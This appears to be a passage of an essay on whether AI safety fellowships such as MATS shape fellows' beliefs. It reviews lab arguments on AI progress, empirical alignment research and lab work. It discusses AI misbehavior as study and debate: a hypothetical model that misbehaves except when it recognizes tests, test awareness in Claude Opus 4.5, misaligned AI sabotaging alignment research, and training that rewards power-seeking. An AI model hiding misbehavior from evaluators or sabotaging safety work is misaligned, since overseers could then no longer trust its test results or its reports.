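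In *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) studied students in four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a semester's teaching from selection. They measured selfishness through experiments and also asked students for their opinions on policy.

The researchers found no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on how selfish students thought other people were, whatever the course taught. Students' opinions on policy also changed little. A 2021 version, *Does economics make you selfish?*, reported one possible exception, that students became somewhat less opposed to very restrictive immigration policies. When researchers test many opinions, one such result can easily occur by chance.

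Economics courses could still have an effect despite this null result. It comes from one university, and students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, which may already have changed them. Ash and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a brief economics lesson changed people's choices in cooperation games. Still, students can evidently spend a semester working with a model that assumes people are selfish without becoming noticeably more selfish.

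### What carries over to a fellowship

| Training | Length | How people ended up in it | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics for judges | Two or three weeks | They applied, and the queue affected when they went | Language, votes and sentences |
| Medical residency | Several years | A match between doctors and programs | Spending per patient |
| Medical school with limits on gifts | Up to four years | They chose the school, but their year decided whether the policy applied | Prescriptions four to six years later |
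| Intermediate microeconomics | One semester | They chose the course | Choices in experiments and opinions |
| MATS | Ten to twelve weeks | They applied, and mentors chose them | Careers, publications and skills |

The judges are the closest comparison to fellows. They chose a short, intensive course with admired teachers, and an industry with an interest in the subject paid for much of it. If the results are right, a few weeks of training can change how experienced professionals do their work, so a fellowship could influence its participants even though it is short and they volunteered.

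But training could affect fellows more or less than it affected judges. Federal judges have their jobs for life, so they had no need to please their economics teachers, whereas a fellow may want a reference or a job from her mentor. She also trains for more weeks and works on her own project. However, many fellows have read about AI safety for years. If the course for judges had less effect once its ideas were familiar, a fellowship might do little to change the beliefs of someone who already knows the standard arguments.

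Three of the four main studies measured what people did at work rather than what they believed. A judge who writes about costs and benefits may have changed his mind or may just have found a useful way to explain his decisions. Researchers studying fellows could look for similar changes in the wording of research proposals or the choice of a next project, and also survey the fellows' beliefs.

The studies of doctors are a reason to follow fellows into their next jobs. If colleagues matter as much as training, a fellow who leaves a lab stream for a university theory group may gradually come to doubt premise 2, while one who joins the lab may become surer of it. A survey on the last day of the fellowship would miss these changes. However, residency lasts much longer than a fellowship, so the spending gap among young doctors is weak evidence of how long the effects of a ten-week program would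 last.

Limits like those on drug companies' gifts are harder to apply to AI safety. A medical school can keep salespeople out and still teach medicine, but in a lab stream the company's employees are the teachers. A program could limit other contact with labs, such as recruiting events, but lab employees would still do the mentoring.

MATS runs three cohorts a year, so it could use the design of the study of judges more directly. Suppose a mentor has chosen ten fellows and can take five in the summer and five in the autumn. A coin toss could decide who starts first, and all ten could answer the survey just before the autumn group begins. The mentor would still get the fellows they wanted, which answers one of MATS's objections to random selection. However, half the fellows would have to wait a few months, and the comparison would end as soon as the second group started.

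## Five lab premises and the reasons given for them

Nobody yet knows whether fellowships change people's beliefs about the five lab premises, but we can check how well the labs have argued for them. A fellow needs an argument to examine if she is to test a premise before accepting it.

Experienced researchers have not settled these questions, though newcomers may assume they did so long ago. FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how they expected AI to develop and what the field should do about it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some improvements, and four expected something quite different. Some said the field had relied too much on theory, some said it had too little independent thought, and some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies. The interviewer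 concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think.

The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the numbers don't measure how common each view was. The interviews ended in February 2024, and no one seems to have repeated them.

Labs have written down some of their reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, along with five assumptions behind the plan and the evidence for each. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is older and less detailed, but it discusses more fully why a safety researcher would want to work at a lab. Anthropic has since changed its mind about part of that document.

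### Very capable AI soon, from present methods

Shah and colleagues assume that the current approach to building AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. They define this approach as using more computing power and data, applying learning and search to them, and finding more efficient algorithms. They say this assumption would be wrong if progress stalled before AI became dangerous or if developers switched to another approach.

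Their case against a stall has three steps:

1. Past progress came mainly from computing power, data and algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Better algorithms halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.
2. These trends can plausibly continue until 2030. An earlier study looked at electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs to process each batch, and found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's should be feasible by then.
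3. More of these inputs should keep making AI more capable. They think the evidence for this step is reasonable but leaves some uncertainty.

The numbers in the first two steps are consistent. Fourfold annual growth produces a 10,000-fold increase in about 6.6 years, or from GPT-4's release in early 2023 to late 2029. Halving every eight months adds another factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year. Together, the two trends would multiply effective computing power by about 11 every year.

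Shah and colleagues doubt that companies will switch to a different approach, because they have invested heavily in the current one and no rival approach is close. They admit that these reasons aren't decisive, since sciences have often changed direction and rising costs could make companies look for something cheaper.

Their argument supports a weaker claim than premise 1. They are highly uncertain about dates, and say only that AI could plausibly match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. That is enough for their purposes, because they want safety methods that a lab could apply at short notice, and these are worth having ready even if the chance of needing them by 2030 is well below half.

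They also define the current approach very broadly. Their two examples of a different approach are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. A major new idea within machine learning would probably count as part of the current approach, whereas under premise 1 no fundamentally new idea is needed.

Two people in FAR AI's interviews explained why such an idea might be needed. Adam Gleave said developers might run out of training data before they reached human-level AI. He was also unsure whether a system trained on short tasks, such as solving a textbook problem, could learn to do long ones, such as writing the textbook. Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He thought people might be making the same mistake with language models.

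Later evidence mostly supports the premise. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025 and that Claude now writes almost all of it, so progress evidently hadn't stalled by then. But the improvement came partly from a large increase in reinforcement learning, not just from making the same kind of model bigger.

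Twelve weeks is too short for fellows to check forecasts of chip production, so most can at best hold this premise through reasoned deference. Fellows with mentors from Google DeepMind may be able to ask someone who worked on the argument, since Neel Nanda and Alex Turner helped write it. But they would be deferring only to the claim that very capable AI might come soon. In its 2025 problem list, Anthropic plans for a world that AI has radically transformed and doesn't explain why to expect one. A fellow who concludes from the list that such AI *will* come soon holds the stronger claim as an unexamined default.

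### What experiments on present models can show

Shah and colleagues trust experiments partly because they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will grow without large jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. A lab can then test its methods on each generation of AI and find mistakes before moving on to the next. The researchers don't assume progress will be slow, because AI that does AI research might get through many small steps in a few months.

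Anthropic gave a simpler reason for empirical research in 2023. It said there are too many possible AI systems, and too many ways for them to fail, to work through by theory alone, so pure theorists may worry about problems that never arise and miss ones that do. It also said the main worry about an empirical approach is that some problems may appear only when AI can deceive people. In the worst case, everything may look fine until then.

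This could happen even if abilities grow smoothly. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it has the chance, but never when it recognizes a test. Its successors follow the same pattern but get better at recognizing tests.

| Generation | Tests the model recognizes | Misbehavior in tests | Misbehavior outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 50% | 10% | 20% |
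| Third | 95% | 1% | 20% |

Researchers who saw only the tests would think that the models were becoming much safer.

Leike considers whether test awareness explains the progress he reports. Anthropic tests models by having one AI try to get another to misbehave while a third judges the result, and its models improved a lot on this measure during 2025. Researchers found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests. The model in the example above would have done worse in tests after losing this ability, but Opus 4.5 became less misaligned as well as less aware of tests. Leike concludes that test awareness probably plays a minor role at Anthropic, though he doesn't claim to know about other companies' models.

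Some theorists object more broadly that the field studies whatever is easiest to study. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to find out what an AI really knows, correctly realizes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for a different kind of work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field will be full of people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters more.

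Wentworth concedes that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes they aren't and refers readers to other essays for the arguments. His essay is therefore better at explaining how the field could have gone wrong than at showing that it did.

Leo Gao, who mentored in MATS's first full cohort, replied that language experts had once dismissed neural networks in a similar way. They said the networks only matched shallow patterns and so had made no progress toward real intelligence. Gao concluded that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like an attack on its core. He added that most work in any field is poor, but some of it can still be good.

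In response, Wentworth proposed judging the work by whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem. He thought interpretability might pass that test if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He dismissed current work on model organisms and scalable oversight as basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. Another participant complained that critics like him kept repeating the general objection without addressing the details of particular papers, which gave experimenters little they could use.

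A reader who later reviewed the essay argued that much of what Wentworth criticized was just sensible prioritization, because people should choose problems they can make progress on, but agreed that labs have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Wentworth had also blamed the field's troubles on recruiting ordinary undergraduates. A commenter familiar with MATS's figures replied that only about 20% of its recent fellows had been undergraduates. This weakens his account of recruitment, although Bob could just as easily be a working engineer.

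Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agrees with the theorists on many points. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he says current models are pretty well aligned, but researchers have mostly faced the easy version of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned models found so far have been bad at hiding their misalignment and often wrote down their plans. He worries most about training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a profitable business, because that could reward it for gaining power. Companies had done little such training when he wrote.

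He proposes recreating the hard problems early in model organisms, where researchers know what is wrong because they put it there. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares these models to the fruit flies that biologists study. The risk is that a fix that works in these models may not work in others, just as a treatment that works in flies may not work in people.

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a physics student wondered whether joining MATS would mean doing streetlight research. One theorist said it would, both during the program and afterward, because of the people the student would meet and the grants he would have to apply for. Someone else replied that fellows could argue about priorities with one another and drop the project later.

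Fellows are better able to test this premise than the other four because their own experiments are evidence about it. Nadia, the imaginary fellow in Anthropic's MATS stream, could check whether her monitor still works on the next model. If it did, she would have tested the premise from one model generation to the next, but not for AI that can fool its overseers. If she never noticed the difference, she would hold that part as an unexamined default. Fellows who study agent foundations will probably hear this objection early, while those in a lab stream might hear it from a mentor like Hubinger or not hear it at all.

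### Whether the best work needs a lab

In 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason for its existence was that safety research needed frontier models. It accepted that experiments could in principle work well enough on smaller models, but gave four reasons to think they wouldn't:

- The most serious problems might appear only in AI that is close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
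- Researchers need to see how methods and risks change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could provide convincing evidence of this.

The second reason is less persuasive now that anyone can download models more capable than those Anthropic had in 2023. The first and last reasons still apply, since the labs will usually have the models closest to human level.

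Anthropic's fellows, who mainly use open models and public interfaces, have still produced important results. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists, and the copy acquired the trait too. The effect generally didn't appear when the two models were built on different base models.

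Companies often train new models on the output of older ones and try to filter out anything harmful, but this result suggests that filtering may not be enough. The main experiments used a small OpenAI model that customers can train through a public interface. The project is therefore evidence that fellows can do without special access to models. It is weaker evidence that they can do without colleagues at a lab, because Samuel Marks of Anthropic was a co-author.

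Other projects do need a lab's cooperation. An outsider couldn't have found the data that taught Opus 4.5 to recognize tests, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. Hubinger also wants to test models on records of how lab researchers use them, to learn whether a model would sabotage real work.

| Project | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning* | A public training interface and open models |
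| A model organism | Any model that researchers can train |
| Finding data that teaches a model to recognize tests | The company's training data |
| Testing for sabotage under realistic conditions | Records of how the lab uses its models |

A fellow could hold a modest version of premise 3, that some important work needs inside access, as a tested conclusion, because there are clear examples of such work. The stronger version, that the best work generally needs inside access, is harder to defend. A fellow who believes it while writing a good paper about an open model has evidence against it in her own project, and she probably hasn't examined the belief. Anthropic publishes its four reasons, but she could easily learn the conclusion from her surroundings instead.

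### AI systems doing the alignment research

Shah and colleagues state premise 4 very directly. They think that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. Their argument starts from another of their assumptions, that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. In chess, for example, the best program had a rating of 3,643 in 2024, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. By the standard formula, that gap of 761 points gives the program an expected score of

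1 / (1 + 10^(−761/400)) ≈ 98.8%.

If AI becomes that much better than people at AI research too, it may create new dangers faster than human safety researchers can study them. The researchers would then need to use AI to keep up.

This shows why labs might need AI to do alignment research, but not that AI will be able to do it well. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI could sabotage the research. Monitoring might stop it from causing a disaster, but wouldn't make it try its best to align its successor. They also say it is hard to predict whether AI will speed up safety research more than capabilities research.

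Leike gives a more direct reason for optimism. He argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they could check its work, because alignment research is what they know best. An AI of that kind could solve the rest of the problem if humans could have solved it.

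He says that Claude has taken over much of his team's routine work, including reading records of what models did and testing models for misalignment. Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet have been able to pass the brainstorming interview his team gives to job applicants. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

But Leike also reports that his team spent much of 2025 working on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where it is difficult to tell whether an answer is good, and made little progress. Choosing a research question is one such task. He hopes to get around the problem by having AI try many ideas and keep the ones that work, or by finding ways to measure progress.

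A reader of Leike's post raised a different problem. Science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes, and copies of one model may all make the same ones. Three reviewers who each miss a subtle error 20% of the time will all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. The reader added that every part of a research project involves small judgments, so people couldn't just check the few steps that seem to need taste.

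Hubinger calls automating alignment research a very good plan, but he doesn't think it frees people from working on the hard problems now. He gives four reasons:

1. Automation will be gradual, so AI will probably still need a lot of human help when the hard problems arrive.
2. People may have to solve some of those problems just to make the AI researcher trustworthy.
3. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask the AI for or whether its answers are good.
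4. If companies are racing, there may not be enough time to leave everything until the end.

Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and expect AI to play a large part in future alignment research, but they put different weight on what people must do first. A fellow who wants to trust Anthropic on this question would therefore have to decide whose view to follow.

She can test part of the premise herself by using AI to write code for her project. For the rest, she must mostly rely on the labs, because much of the evidence comes from inside them. She can have reasons for deferring to them, but those reasons are weak because the companies reporting the progress also sell the tools. The entry on scalable oversight in Anthropic's problem list doesn't help her much, because it contains no argument that AI will do most of the research.

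### Labs will build it anyway

Anthropic gave its case for premise 5 in 2023. It said it might prefer AI progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It thought safety research needed frontier models, so it concluded that people who cared about safety had to build and study them. Otherwise, it argued, the most careful researchers would always be working on systems far behind the most dangerous ones. It admitted that its own work could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and called this a difficult trade-off.

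The company also said that if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, it would collect the evidence and try to get the world to stop. If the problem was nearly that hard, the company might put its effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. It said it should act as if it might be in one of those situations until it had good evidence otherwise.

In 2023, Anthropic planned to make public commitments not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless they met safety standards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company has dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from an internet forum, a critic also charges that Anthropic's leaders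 gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. The critic says that Anthropic later released models that it said did so, without clearly admitting that its policy had changed.

Andy Matuschak's notes on the 2023 essay point out that Anthropic didn't discuss the incentives facing its founders, funders and employees, who could all gain enormously from moving faster. This may be the biggest gap in the essay's argument. Anthropic also didn't explain how its work would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety research.

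Wentworth suggests how incentives could affect which ideas a lab adopts, even if everyone is sincere. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and asks two safety thinkers for advice. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other has a theory that, read generously, might sometimes justify racing, and the chief executive makes it the company's official view. If something like this happens, newcomers at a lab will mostly meet experts who think working there is reasonable. Wentworth doesn't show that any actual lab chose its views this way.

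The premise also treats development as inevitable, which might be true if one researcher leaves but not if many do. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers. If one leaves, the lab hires a replacement and carries on. If 60 leave, it may have to delay a release because it can't test the model properly. Each of the 60 could be right that the lab would carry on without her, but wrong to conclude that it would do the same without all of them. The lab might also release the model without the tests, in which case their leaving would have made things worse.

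A pause in training would only partly test the forecast. If a lab stopped training its newest model for a month because of a safety problem, that would show that a lab can stop important work even while competing with others. But the lab could finish the same model a month later, so the pause wouldn't show that it would ever give up on building very capable AI.

Such a pause also wouldn't settle the other half of premise 5, that helping from inside is worthwhile. If safety staff had found the problem and persuaded the company to stop, that would be a strong argument for joining them. But the company might have stopped because of bad publicity or fear of regulation, in which case people outside the lab might deserve more of the credit. Even if safety staff had helped, they might also have made it easier for the company to continue afterward.

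There isn't enough evidence to say whether most fellows have examined this premise. Some probably absorb it from a program that treats a lab job as the natural next step. Others will have thought about it carefully before they applied, because whether to work at a lab is a well-known moral question in AI safety. Programs could learn more by asking former fellows what would have changed their decision to accept or turn down a lab job.
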